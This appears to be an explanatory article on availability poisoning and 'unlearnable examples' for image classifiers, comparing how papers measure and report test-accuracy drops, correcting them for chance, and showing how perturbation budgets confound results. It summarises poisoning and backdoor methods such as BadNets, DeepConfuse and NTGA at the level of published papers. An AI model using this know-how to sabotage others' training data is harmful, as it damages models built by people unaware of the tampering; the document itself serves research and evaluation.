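# Measuring attacks on training data by the drop in test accuracy

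## Attacks on training data and the experiment that measures them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Almost all image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic operations using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by running labelled pictures through the network in small batches. For each batch, it computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the correct labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the pictures is an epoch, and training usually takes dozens of epochs or more. Because the weights depend on the training pictures, someone who can change the pictures before training can change the network without direct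 access to it.

The network learns from a collection of labelled pictures called the training set. The test set is a second labelled collection that is not used in training, and accuracy is the percentage of test pictures that the trained network labels correctly. The two sets are separate because a large network can memorise its training pictures, and labelling a memorised picture correctly is no evidence that the network can label a new one.

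The chance level is the accuracy a program would get by guessing blindly. With equally common classes, it is 50% for two classes, 10% for ten and 1% for a hundred. An accuracy of 12% therefore means near-total failure on a ten-class task but some learning on a hundred-class one.

Training also involves chance. The weights start at random values and the pictures arrive in random order, both set by a number called the random seed. Changing only the seed produces a slightly different network, usually with a slightly different accuracy. Everything else about how a network trains is called the training recipe: the architecture (how its layers fit together), the loss, the optimiser that updates the weights, any augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the pictures during training), the number of epochs and the rule for stopping.

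### Kinds of attack

NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks on such systems partly by the stage at which they happen. After training, an attacker can alter the network's inputs. A change too faint for a person to notice can make the network misread a photograph, which researchers then call an adversarial example. During training, an attacker can alter the data, the labels, the code or the weights, and NIST calls all of these attacks poisoning. Attacking during training is harder in one respect, because whoever alters the data has to predict how the changes will affect a network that has not been trained yet. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) point out in *Learning to Confuse* that an attack on a finished classifier involves no two-party game, because the classifier is fixed.

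Poisoning attacks also differ in what the attacker wants to break. A targeted attack aims to make the network misclassify a few chosen test images, for example by giving one face the wrong name. A backdoor attack plants a trigger. In BadNets, which NIST counts as the first backdoor attack, Gu and colleagues in 2017 added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The network learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. A backdoored network works normally on images without the patch, so its owner notices nothing. Because overall test accuracy barely changes under either kind of attack, researchers instead report a success rate, which for a backdoor is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the attacker's class. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026), for example, uses this score under the name "attack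 success rate" (ASR).

In an availability attack, the attacker tries to make the network fail on ordinary images of every kind. The name comes from computer security, where an attack on availability stops people from using a service at all. The idea predates deep learning on images. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms. The drop in test accuracy is the natural score for an availability attack because it directly measures the damage the attacker wants to cause.

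The crudest availability attack flips labels, and NIST notes that it may need to alter a large share of the training data to work. More recent image attacks are called "clean-label" because they change only the pixels and leave every label correct. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, stress that this makes the attacks hard for whoever trains the network to deal with. An expert who rechecks the labels finds nothing wrong, and if the attacker has altered every image, discarding the altered ones leaves nothing to train on.

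### Saboteurs and owners

Tao and colleagues are concerned with sabotage. Companies scrape training images from unknown users and public websites, so anyone who wants to harm a company can post altered images for it to collect. The paper's evidence that this happens in practice is thin. It cites an accusation that the antivirus firm Kaspersky had poisoned competing products, which the firm denied, and a survey of 28 organisations whose practitioners feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. A saboteur would also find it hard to go unnoticed, because according to NIST the damage from availability attacks is usually large enough to show up in routine performance monitoring.

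Discovery matters less to an owner who wants to protect data. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, give the example of a person who posts a selfie. The photo should look flawless as a profile picture but be useless to a company that trains a model on it. Their stated aim is a network that does no better than random guessing on normal images. If a scraper notices the failure and deletes the photo, the owner still gets what they wanted, though the scraper may try to remove the perturbation instead. Yuan and Wu (2021), in *Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, describe healthcare and music-streaming services that hold private or copyrighted data. Feng and colleagues imagine an organisation that releases data for peer assessment but does not want the recipients to build a good model from it.

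Researchers now usually justify these attacks as protection. In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare this protection with lawsuits such as *Getty Images v. Stability AI* and with the EU AI Act's requirement that developers of general-purpose models publish summaries of their training content. They argue that courts and regulators respond after misuse, whereas a technical measure has to be in the image before the owner releases it.

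The attacker's motive also affects how much of the training set they can alter. An outsider normally controls only a fraction of it, while an institution that publishes its own dataset controls all of it, which is why Yuan and Wu perturb the entire training set. In the selfie case, Huang and colleagues assume that the owner can alter only their own portion of the data, but their main experiments perturb every training image, which they call an extreme case. This nevertheless became the standard set-up in the literature, and *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) adopts it, citing earlier work.

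### Many names, and two words that trade places

Feng and colleagues used the term "training time adversarial data" in 2019. By 2021, Huang and colleagues were using "unlearnable examples", Tao and colleagues "delusive attacks", and Yuan and Wu "generalization attacks". Yuan and Wu add in a footnote that security researchers speak of poisoning availability attacks. The term "perturbative availability poisons" followed in 2023. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) list nearly all of these in one sentence of *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* as names for a single family.

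An availability attack is any alteration of training data that aims to lower accuracy on all clean test images. Unlearnable examples are what it produces when the alterations are small perturbations, usually across the whole training set. This usage is broader, more common and more convenient than that of Zhu, Yu and Gao (2024). Their paper, *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, associates availability attacks with changes to a small portion of the training data, and treats unlearnable examples as the special case in which the attacker perturbs all of it by small amounts.

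The words for the people involved cause more trouble, because they flip from paper to paper.

| Work | Who alters the images | Who trains on them |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | attacker | defender |
| Yuan and Wu | attacker, possibly the data owner | third party |
| Huang and colleagues | defender | unauthorised user |
| Liu and colleagues | defender | attacker |
| Zhang and colleagues | protector | adversary |

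Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, follow the convention of calling the perturbation of images a defence, so they count a technique that makes the images useful for training again as an attack. Tao and colleagues call a technique with the same effect a defence. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, call the same method both a data protection approach and an attack. The choice of terms doesn't affect the mathematics, but a reader who sees "strong defence" in an abstract has to check who is defending what. From here on, "attacker" always means the party who alters the training data, including an owner who does so to protect it, and "victim model" means the network that trains on that data.

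### What the attacker adds to an image

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, commonly on a scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation is a second grid of the same size, filled with small positive and negative numbers, that the attacker adds to the image. The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much each number can change. A common budget is 8/255, which allows a change of at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Huang and colleagues take changes this small to be invisible to people.

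Perturbations come in two forms. A sample-wise perturbation adds a different pattern to each image, so that xᵢ becomes xᵢ + δᵢ. A class-wise perturbation adds the same pattern to every image with the same label, so that xᵢ becomes xᵢ + δ(yᵢ), where yᵢ is the label. For 50,000 training images in ten classes, the sample-wise form needs 50,000 patterns and the class-wise form needs ten. Huang and colleagues note that class-wise perturbations are easier to produce and apply, but also easier to expose.

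Class-wise patterns might work by giving the network a shortcut. If every cat image carries one faint pattern and every truck image another, the network can predict the training labels from the patterns and ignore the objects. Clean test images lack the patterns, so a network that relied on them does badly there. Sample-wise patterns are harder to explain because no two images share one. Huang and colleagues proposed that each of their patterns pushes the loss on its image close to zero in advance, leaving training nothing to correct. The experiments in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* suggest that sample-wise patterns also act as shortcuts, because those within a class can have enough in common for even a simple linear classifier to tell the classes apart from the patterns alone.

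The attacker wants the perturbations that make a trained network do worst on clean images, but judging any candidate set requires training a network on it first. Yuan and Wu explain that exact and efficient solutions exist only for simpler (convex) models, so attacks on deep networks rely on approximations. These usually involve a stand-in for the victim model, called a surrogate, which may be very different from the victim model itself. Huang and colleagues train a surrogate for some steps, adjust the perturbations to lower its loss, and repeat until its error rate falls below a threshold. Feng and colleagues train a second network to generate the perturbations. Yuan and Wu replace the training run with a formula that approximates how very wide networks learn, and Liu and colleagues use a linear classifier.

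### The datasets

Most published measurements come from a few datasets, three of which recur throughout. MNIST contains grey-level images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes, including aeroplanes, cats and ships. ImageNet is far larger, and its standard version has 1,000 classes. Its photographs vary in size, but networks usually receive them at 224 by 224 pixels. Papers on availability attacks mostly use a subset of ImageNet. Feng and colleagues used two classes, bulbuls (a songbird) and jellyfish, while others use a hundred.

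Convenience explains much of this choice. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, recommend MNIST to people who want to try out methods on real data without much preparatory work. CIFAR-10, released in 2009, has become a widely used benchmark for image classification, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Small images also reduce computation, which matters because every altered version of a dataset needs at least one network trained from scratch. Computing the perturbations can also take a long time. Liu and colleagues put one well-known method at more than 15 hours of GPU time for CIFAR-10 alone. Researchers also follow precedent. Feng and colleagues used all three datasets in 2019, and Yuan and Wu later used the same three, including the same bulbul and jellyfish classes.

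### The experiment in outline

Suppose an attacker perturbs the training images of CIFAR-10 without changing their labels. The clean set is the original training set, and the perturbed set is the training set with the perturbed images.

The experimenter first trains a network with random starting weights on the clean set (Liu and colleagues, for example, train for 100 epochs) and measures its accuracy on clean test images. This network is the matched clean control. The experimenter then uses exactly the same recipe to train a second network, the victim model, on the perturbed set. The victim model has the same architecture as the control and also starts from random weights. The accuracy drop is the control's accuracy minus the victim model's accuracy on the same clean test images.

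The test images have to be clean for the measurement to detect an attack. If someone receives a perturbed dataset and holds back part of it for testing, the test images will be perturbed too. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, a model trained on unlearnable data has high accuracy on held-back perturbed images but very low accuracy on clean ones.

The control, the same network trained the same way on clean data, matters just as much and is easier to neglect. A small network, or one trained too briefly, scores poorly even on clean data, so low accuracy after training on perturbed data may not be due to the perturbations. Subtracting that accuracy from the control's shows how much the perturbations lowered it. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) treats test accuracy after training on the perturbed data as the empirical measure of unlearnability, and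 many papers rank attacks by that figure alone.

Subtracting the test accuracy of a model trained on attacked data from that of a model trained on clean data removes only the effects that the two runs share. The runs may have started from different random seeds, which can also change the accuracy. The result also depends on how large the attacker allowed the perturbations to be and how many images the attacker perturbed, as well as on the experimenter's choice of dataset, training recipe and when to measure accuracy. Changing any of these can change the measured drop for the same attack method, so the drop alone doesn't show how much is due to the attack and how much to the experimental setup.

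## How the accuracy drop is calculated, and what the first studies reported

The attacker's search for the most damaging perturbations is an optimisation problem with a second one, the victim model's training, inside it. Liu and colleagues write it as follows, and other papers use close variants:

> Choose δ₁, …, δₙ to maximise the average of ℓ(f(x; ŵ), y) over clean test images,
>
> where ŵ is the w that minimises the average of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; w), yᵢ) over the n training images,
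>
> and ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i.

The middle line is ordinary training on the perturbed images, where xᵢ, yᵢ and δᵢ are the i-th image, its label and its perturbation. Here w denotes all the network's weights, f(x; w) is the network's output for an image x with those weights, ℓ is the loss, and ŵ denotes the weights that training produces. The top line gives the attacker's goal of maximizing the trained network's loss on clean test images x with labels y. The bottom line keeps every perturbation within the budget ε.

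The attacker can influence the weights only through the perturbations. Changing a single pixel changes ŵ, so an exact solution would mean tracing the effect of every pixel in the dataset through the whole training run. The attacker also usually doesn't have the test images, so Feng and colleagues put the clean versions of the training images in the top line instead, and Yuan and Wu used a held-out 15% of the training images.

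The objective is defined in terms of loss, but papers report accuracy. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on every image. One that gives the correct class a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of about 9.2. Taken literally, the objective therefore favours a network that is confidently wrong over one that is guessing.

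Some attacks leave the loss on clean test images out of their objective. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an objective in which the attacker and the victim both minimise the loss on the perturbed training images, as in the method of Huang and colleagues. The attacker relies on the perturbations acting as shortcuts. Researchers score these attacks by test accuracy, as they do the others, although the drop is a side effect that the attacker hopes for.

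### Raw and corrected drops

The raw accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, with both words referring to the training set. It is in percentage points, and how much a point means depends on the number of classes. Suppose an attack takes a network from 90% to 55%. On a two-class task, where guessing gives 50%, almost nothing is left of what the network had learned. On a ten-class task the same network is still right more than five times as often as a guesser. Dividing by the distance between clean accuracy and chance takes this into account:

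> corrected drop = (clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance level)

The corrected drop is 0 if the perturbations had no effect and 1 if the victim model's accuracy is at chance. In the example, it is 35/40, or 0.88, for two classes and 35/80, or 0.44, for ten classes. Calculating it requires only the two accuracies and the number of classes.

The accuracy drop divided by the clean accuracy's distance from chance goes above 1 when the victim model does worse than guessing. Values above 1 can't be compared between datasets because the maximum varies. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the maximum is the clean accuracy divided by its distance from chance. For a clean accuracy of 90%, that is 2.25 with two classes, 1.13 with ten and 1.01 with a hundred.

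"Drop" has a third meaning in the literature: the fall in accuracy as a percentage of the clean accuracy. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* describes a fall from 95.12% to 28.12% on CIFAR-10 as a drop of over 70%. The raw drop is 67 points, which is 70.4% of the clean accuracy, and the corrected drop is 0.79. All three numbers describe the same two networks, so a drop given as a percentage needs to be checked against the accuracies used to calculate it.

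### DeepConfuse, 2019

Feng and colleagues' method, DeepConfuse, trains two networks against each other. The first is a noise generator, which takes an image and returns a perturbation of the same size. Its final layer multiplies ε by a tanh function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, so no pixel can change by more than ε. The second is a classifier that the attacker trains privately as a surrogate for the victim's. The attacker searches for good generator weights, and the generator then produces a perturbation for every image.

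Alternating single steps between the two networks did not converge, so Feng and colleagues ran 500 rounds of two stages each. In the first stage, the imagined victim starts from new random weights and trains on images from the generator, which stays fixed. The program stores the victim's weights at every step. In the second stage, the program goes back through the stored weights. At each step, it computes how a single training update on perturbed images would change the victim, then measures the updated victim's loss on the clean versions of those images. It shifts the generator's weights in the direction that raises this loss.

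The method therefore replaces the full training run in the objective with many single updates. Storing every step takes a lot of memory, so Feng and colleagues also give a version in which a copy of the generator learns while the victim trains. The copy replaces the original generator at the end of the round.

The networks were small, even for 2019. The imagined victim for MNIST had two convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image), with 20 and 50 channels, followed by a layer of 500 units. For CIFAR-10 and the two-class ImageNet subset, it had five convolutional layers with between 32 and 128 channels. The generator compressed the image through four convolutional layers and then expanded it through four more, except on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues used a larger network called a U-Net. The budget ε, which limits the size of the perturbation, also differed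 between datasets. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, it was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for the ImageNet subset and 0.032 for CIFAR-10.

Feng and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives their mean test accuracies in per cent, with standard deviations, and the two drops calculated from the means.

| Dataset | Classes | Trained on clean set | Trained on perturbed set | Raw drop (points) | Corrected drop |
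|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.32 ± 0.05 | 0.25 ± 0.04 | 99.07 | 1.11 |
| ImageNet subset | 2 | 88.5 ± 2.32 | 54.2 ± 11.19 | 34.3 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 77.28 ± 0.17 | 28.77 ± 2.80 | 48.51 | 0.72 |

The attack caused its smallest raw drop on ImageNet, 34.3 percentage points, but the clean network there was only 38.5 points above chance, so the attack removed 0.89 of what it could have. On CIFAR-10 it removed 48.51 of a possible 67.28 points, or 0.72, and the victim model was still right nearly three times as often as random guessing. Correcting for chance therefore reverses the order of the two datasets. The new order is not very secure, because the ImageNet accuracies varied so much between runs that one standard deviation is worth 0.29 on the corrected scale, more than the 0.17 difference between the datasets.

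Feng and colleagues suspected that the victim models were learning the noise instead of the objects. To check, they gave the trained classifiers the perturbations without the images. When the generator made the perturbations from test images, the classifiers predicted the correct class 95.15% of the time on MNIST, 93.00% on ImageNet and 72.98% on CIFAR-10. The datasets rank in the same order by corrected drop, which fits the explanation, but three datasets with three different budgets can't establish much.

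The attack also worked on classifiers unlike the one it was designed against. On MNIST, Feng and colleagues trained networks of half and double the size on the perturbed digits, as well as two older methods that are not neural networks, a random forest and a support vector machine. All of them did poorly.

### NTGA, 2021

The formula that replaces the training run in Yuan and Wu's Neural Tangent Generalization Attack (NTGA) comes from a result about very wide neural networks. As the layers of a network get wider, its behaviour during training depends less and less on its particular starting weights. In the limit, a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel determines the average prediction of such networks. The kernel takes two images and returns a number for how similar they are from the point of view of that type of network. The average prediction for a set of held-out images after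 training for a time t is then

> prediction(t) = K′ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) Y

Here K is the table of similarities between every pair of perturbed training images, and K′ holds the similarities between the clean held-out images and the perturbed training images. Y contains the training labels, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. At t = 0, before training starts, the bracket is zero, so every prediction is zero. As t grows, the exponential term shrinks toward zero and the formula approaches the prediction of a network that fits all its training labels exactly.

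The formula doesn't include the network's weights, so the attacker can use it to calculate how badly a network trained on a set of perturbed images would do on the held-out ones. The attacker can then calculate which way to move each pixel to make the network do worse. Yuan and Wu take ten such steps and clip the perturbations to the budget after each one. The attacker has to choose in advance the time t in the victim's training at which the attack should take effect. This choice matters because people often stop training early.

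The formula requires the inverse of K, which is hard to compute for large datasets. With 50,000 images, K would have 2.5 billion entries. Yuan and Wu therefore split the training set into blocks (of 4,000 images for CIFAR-10) and solve each one separately. They report that CIFAR-10 took five hours, compared with five to seven days for DeepConfuse.

They made perturbations with two surrogates, one based on infinitely wide fully connected networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and one on infinitely wide convolutional networks. They tested six values of t, from 1 to infinity, on up to five victim models, and averaged every result over five runs. Yuan and Wu summarise all this on their project page in three pairs of numbers: 99% to 15% on MNIST, 92% to 33% on CIFAR-10 and 99% to 72% on two-class ImageNet. The closest matches in the paper's tables are these:

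| Headline | Accuracies in the paper | Victim model | Surrogate | t | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 99 to 15 | 99.49 to 15.64 | small convolutional network | convolutional | 64 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 92 to 33 | 91.92 to 33.29 | ResNet18 | convolutional | 8 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, 99 to 72 | 98.40 to 72.80 | DenseNet121 | fully connected | 1 | 0.53 |

ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are standard convolutional networks with 18 and 121 layers. Each headline figure comes from a different victim model and a different value of t. The MNIST test was also easier for the attacker, who knew the victim's architecture but not its weights. In the other two tests, the attacker knew neither.

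The headline ImageNet pair doesn't exactly match the results for any victim model. Only ResNet18 had a clean accuracy above 99%, at 99.80%, and its accuracy never fell below 76.40%. The 72 most likely belongs to DenseNet121, whose clean accuracy of 98.40% would round to 98. This is probably a small slip. The headline also leaves out the attack's best ImageNet result, which is odder. With t = 8, a small convolutional network fell from 96.00% to 62.40%, a corrected drop of 0.73 compared with 0.53 for the headline pair. The project page's summary tables omit this result because the page treats t = 1 as the best setting for ImageNet.

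Yuan and Wu chose the "best" t for each dataset after seeing the results, an advantage a real attacker would not have. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the advantage is slight as long as t is small. With the convolutional surrogate, accuracy was 34.74% at t = 1, 33.29% at t = 8 and 34.92% at t = 64. The attack largely failed at t = infinity, where accuracy was 81.45%.

The lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy in the paper's two main tables is 20.63%, for a fully connected network that reached only 49.57% on clean data. Its raw drop is 29 points, about half of the 59-point drop for ResNet18, which fell to the headline 33.29%. Perturbed accuracy alone makes the attack look stronger on the fully connected network, and the raw drop makes it look twice as strong on ResNet18. The corrected drops are 0.73 and 0.72, so the attack removed nearly the same share of what each network had learned.

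Yuan and Wu also ran DeepConfuse themselves and found it considerably weaker than Feng and colleagues had reported, including on MNIST.

### At chance, or as low as possible

Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have never agreed on what these attacks should achieve, so an MNIST accuracy of 0.25% could be either an extraordinary success or a sign that something has gone wrong. They sort earlier papers into two groups. In four papers, including the one by Huang and colleagues, an attack is considered better the closer accuracy comes to random guessing. In eight others, including those by Feng and colleagues and by Yuan and Wu, the goal is to push accuracy as low as possible.

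The two standards agree as long as the victim model's accuracy stays above chance, as it does in most published results, but they disagree below chance. The MNIST result is about as far below chance as a result can be. Guessing would get about 1,000 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits right, give or take a few dozen, and the victim model got about 25. A network whose answers were unrelated to the digit shown would also score about 10%, even if it always answered "3", because about a tenth of the digits are threes. To get only about 25 right, a network has to tell the digits apart and label them incorrectly.

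A network can avoid the right answer just by ruling out one digit in ten, so the accuracy doesn't show how finely it tells the digits apart. Feng and colleagues ran another, more informative experiment, in which they changed the attacker's goal from any wrong answer to a particular one. The victim model should call every 1 a 2, every 2 a 3, and so on up to 9, which it should call 0. To do this, they replaced the correct label y in the top line of the objective with the shifted label and minimised the loss instead of maximising it. The rest of the method stayed the same.

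After training on these images, the victim model gave the intended wrong answer for 79.7% of clean test digits. Its accuracy was 1.48%, for a corrected drop of 1.10, which is near-perfect for an attack judged by lowest accuracy. Yet the network had learned a great deal about handwriting from the perturbed images, since subtracting one from each of its answers gives the correct digit 79.7% of the time. A few correctly labelled digits would be enough to discover that the answers are off by one.

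Under the original attack, the victim model classified 0.00% of digits as one higher than they were. If its wrong answers had been spread evenly over the nine other digits, that share would have been about 11%. So the mistakes in the original experiment also followed a pattern, although the attack wasn't designed to produce one.

Liu and colleagues prefer the random-guessing standard for this reason. They note that a network with low accuracy may still have learned features, and cite a 2022 attack whose victim model maps one class to another. For them, an unlearnable image is one that contributes nothing to training. This standard suits an owner who wants to keep a photo from being useful. A saboteur has less reason to care what the network has learned as long as its answers are wrong, so 0.25% accuracy is a better result than 10%. The early papers oddly pair the saboteur's standard with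 the owner's motive. Feng and colleagues, for example, describe an organisation that releases data for peer assessment. A recipient who can rename the model's outputs may end up with the model that the organisation wanted to prevent.

Papers from 2026 still mix two standards, that lower accuracy is better and that accuracy closer to random guessing is better. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, state that lower accuracy means stronger protection, but elsewhere praise their method for keeping the network's features close to random guessing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, also treat lower accuracy as better, but describe their 13.26% on CIFAR-10 as comparable to guessing. Even Liu and colleagues are inconsistent, since most of their CIFAR-10 tables carry the note that closer to 10% is better, but one in the appendix is marked "lower is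 better".

The confusion matters little for these numbers, since nearly all of them are above chance. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) proposes a measure called unlearnable distance, so that evaluations don't depend on accuracy alone. It estimates how many of a network's weights can still learn usefully during training on the perturbed set, and divides that by the number for the same architecture on the clean set. A small ratio means that the perturbed images contributed little to training.

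### Figures from 2026

Recent attacks bring CIFAR-10 accuracy much closer to chance than DeepConfuse or NTGA did in their original papers. They also work, at least sometimes, on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet where chance is 1%. Liu and colleagues report that their own method, Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), lowers test accuracy to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and 2.26% on ImageNet-100.

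Developers who test their own attacks have a stake in the result, so independent comparisons are useful. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for keeping data out of models, includes new tests of six existing attacks. The table shows four of them alongside PIL and DUNE, the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues. Every victim model is a ResNet18. The accuracies are in per cent, with corrected drops in brackets.

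| Attack | Tested by | CIFAR-10, clean to perturbed | ImageNet-100, clean to perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL | Liu and colleagues | 92.11 to 12.77 (0.97) | 66.00 to 2.26 (0.98) |
| DUNE | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | no control given, 13.26 | no control given, 6.78 |
| Targeted Adversarial Poisoning | *SoK* | 94.50 to 9.10 (1.01) | 63.42 to 6.38 (0.91) |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | *SoK* | 94.50 to 20.61 (0.87) | 63.42 to 17.70 (0.73) |
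| Error-minimising, class-wise | *SoK* | 94.50 to 13.27 (0.96) | 63.42 to 47.26 (0.26) |
| Transferable Unlearnable Examples | *SoK* | 94.50 to 10.07 (1.00) | 63.42 to 56.16 (0.12) |

Huang and colleagues developed the error-minimising attacks. On CIFAR-10, Transferable Unlearnable Examples reduced test accuracy almost exactly to chance. On ImageNet-100, they removed only about an eighth of what the network would otherwise have learned. A strong CIFAR-10 result is evidently a poor guide to how well an attack will work on larger photographs.

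DUNE has no corrected drops because the main comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues lacks a matched clean control. They say only that models trained on clean data reach between 80% and 90%. DUNE also builds on label shifting, but differently from Feng and colleagues. It alters each training image so that, to an already trained network, the image resembles a class three places further along the list, while the label stays correct. Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed DUNE to withstand attempts to remove the perturbations, and its results are less remarkable when no one tries to remove them. In their ImageNet-100 test, the older error-minimising attack lowered accuracy to 2.80%, while DUNE lowered it to 6.78%.

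That 2.80% is hard to reconcile with *SoK*, where the two versions of the error-minimising attack left ResNet18 with test accuracies of 17.70% and 47.26%. Reported accuracies for NTGA on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 vary similarly. Yuan and Wu measured 33.29% in 2021. Liu and colleagues, using the perturbed images Yuan and Wu had released, got 30.22%, and Wang, Ni and colleagues got 11.83%. The corrected drops are 0.72, 0.75 and 0.98.

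## How the size of the perturbation changes the result

The 2.80% test accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured for the error-minimising attack on ImageNet-100 may be so low because the perturbations were unusually large. They ran the attack with the default settings of its official code. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) notes that this code allows changes of up to 16/255 for ImageNet. DUNE's pixel-level perturbations were limited to 8/255. If Wang and colleagues kept that default, their table ranks DUNE against an older attack that was allowed changes twice as large.

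### Norms and clipping

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so a perturbation is a list of 3,072 changes. The L-infinity norm of the list is its largest entry, ignoring signs. The L2 norm is its geometric length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An L-infinity budget limits each change separately, while an L2 budget limits only their combined size, so the attacker can change a few numbers a lot by changing the others less.

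Most attacks adjust the perturbation in small steps and force it back inside the budget after each one. For an L-infinity budget, Wang and colleagues do this with a formula that others use too:

> new value = min(max(proposed value, original − ε), original + ε)

With an L-infinity budget of ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Clipping reduces a proposed value of 115 to 108 and leaves 103 unchanged. For an L2 budget, the usual method is to multiply the whole perturbation by ε divided by its L2 norm whenever that norm exceeds ε. This makes the pattern fainter but keeps its shape. L-infinity clipping can change the shape because it shrinks only the changes larger than ε.

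### Budgets that look alike and are not

Feng and colleagues let DeepConfuse change each pixel by up to 30% of the pixel range on MNIST, 10% on the ImageNet subset and 3.2% on CIFAR-10, or about 77, 26 and 8 steps out of 255. The MNIST limit is large enough to turn a black background pixel dark grey. Accuracy fell by 99 points on MNIST and 49 on CIFAR-10, but the attacker could change each MNIST pixel more than nine times as much. The results therefore don't show whether accuracy fell further on MNIST because digits are easier to attack or because the perturbations could be larger.

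Switching to the L2 norm doesn't settle how to compare perturbation sizes across datasets. If an image has d numbers and each can change by up to ε, the perturbation's L2 length can be at most ε√d. This limit is 8.4 for MNIST, 38.8 for ImageNet and 1.77 for CIFAR-10. ImageNet now has the largest budget because its images contain many more numbers.

The same conversion helps with tables that mix norms. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the usual limit of 8/255 per value allows an L2 length of up to 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74. Liu and colleagues hold most of the attacks they compare to 8/255, but follow the original papers in holding two of them to an L2 length of 1. A length of 1 is enough to change every value by 4.6/255, or a third of them by 8/255. It is also enough to change a single value from 0 to 255, which would exceed the 8/255 limit. Each limit therefore allows some changes that the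 other does not, although an attack that changes every value by 8/255 is 1.74 times as long as the L2 limit allows.

The One-Pixel Shortcut (OPS) is not held to a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. It changes one pixel in each image, in the same way for every image of a class. Turning a black pixel white changes its three color values from 0 to 1, which gives the perturbation an L2 length of √3, or 1.73. Changing every value in the image by 8/255 gives almost the same L2 length, but the OPS change is 32 times as large in the L-infinity norm. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 15.35% for OPS. Whether that is impressive for a perturbation of its size depends on which norm is used to measure the size.

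Even a single attack can have several budgets. LSP, the attack proposed in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, adds linearly separable patterns, meaning patterns that a linear classifier can sort by class. Three papers tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18:

| Tested by | Budget | Clean to perturbed accuracy (%) | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | L2 length of 1 | 91.45 to 23.92 | 0.83 |
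| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | L2 length of 1.30 | 94.37 to 25.75 | 0.81 |
| Cai and colleagues | 8/255 | 94.66 to 13.54 | 0.96 |

Cai and colleagues changed LSP's perturbation budget to match their own attack's and got the strongest result. The training recipes also differed, so the budget may not fully explain the result.

### Thresholds

Feng and colleagues also varied the budget ε on MNIST, from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05. Accuracy dropped suddenly between ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.20 rather than falling steadily. They suspected the drop was linked to a theoretical guarantee about robustness at ε = 0.1, but did not investigate further.

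A result at a single budget doesn't show where such a threshold lies. Suppose one attack starts to work at 0.05 and another at 0.20. Tested at 0.3, the two look equally strong, but at 0.1 the first looks excellent and the second useless. An owner who wants to spoil their pictures as little as possible needs to know the smallest budget that works, and neither test shows it. The well-known test accuracy of 0.25% on MNIST was measured at ε = 0.3, well above the budget at which the attack began to work.

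Cai and colleagues tested their attack, FUSE, at five budgets and got quite a different result. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-100 has images the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but divided into a hundred classes, and SVHN has photographs of house numbers in ten classes.

| ε | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 11.00 | 1.59 | 11.31 |
| 4/255 | 10.43 | 1.27 | 10.33 |
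| 8/255 | 9.41 | 1.10 | 8.11 |
| 16/255 | 9.36 | 0.99 | 7.98 |
| 32/255 | 8.53 | 0.71 | 5.96 |

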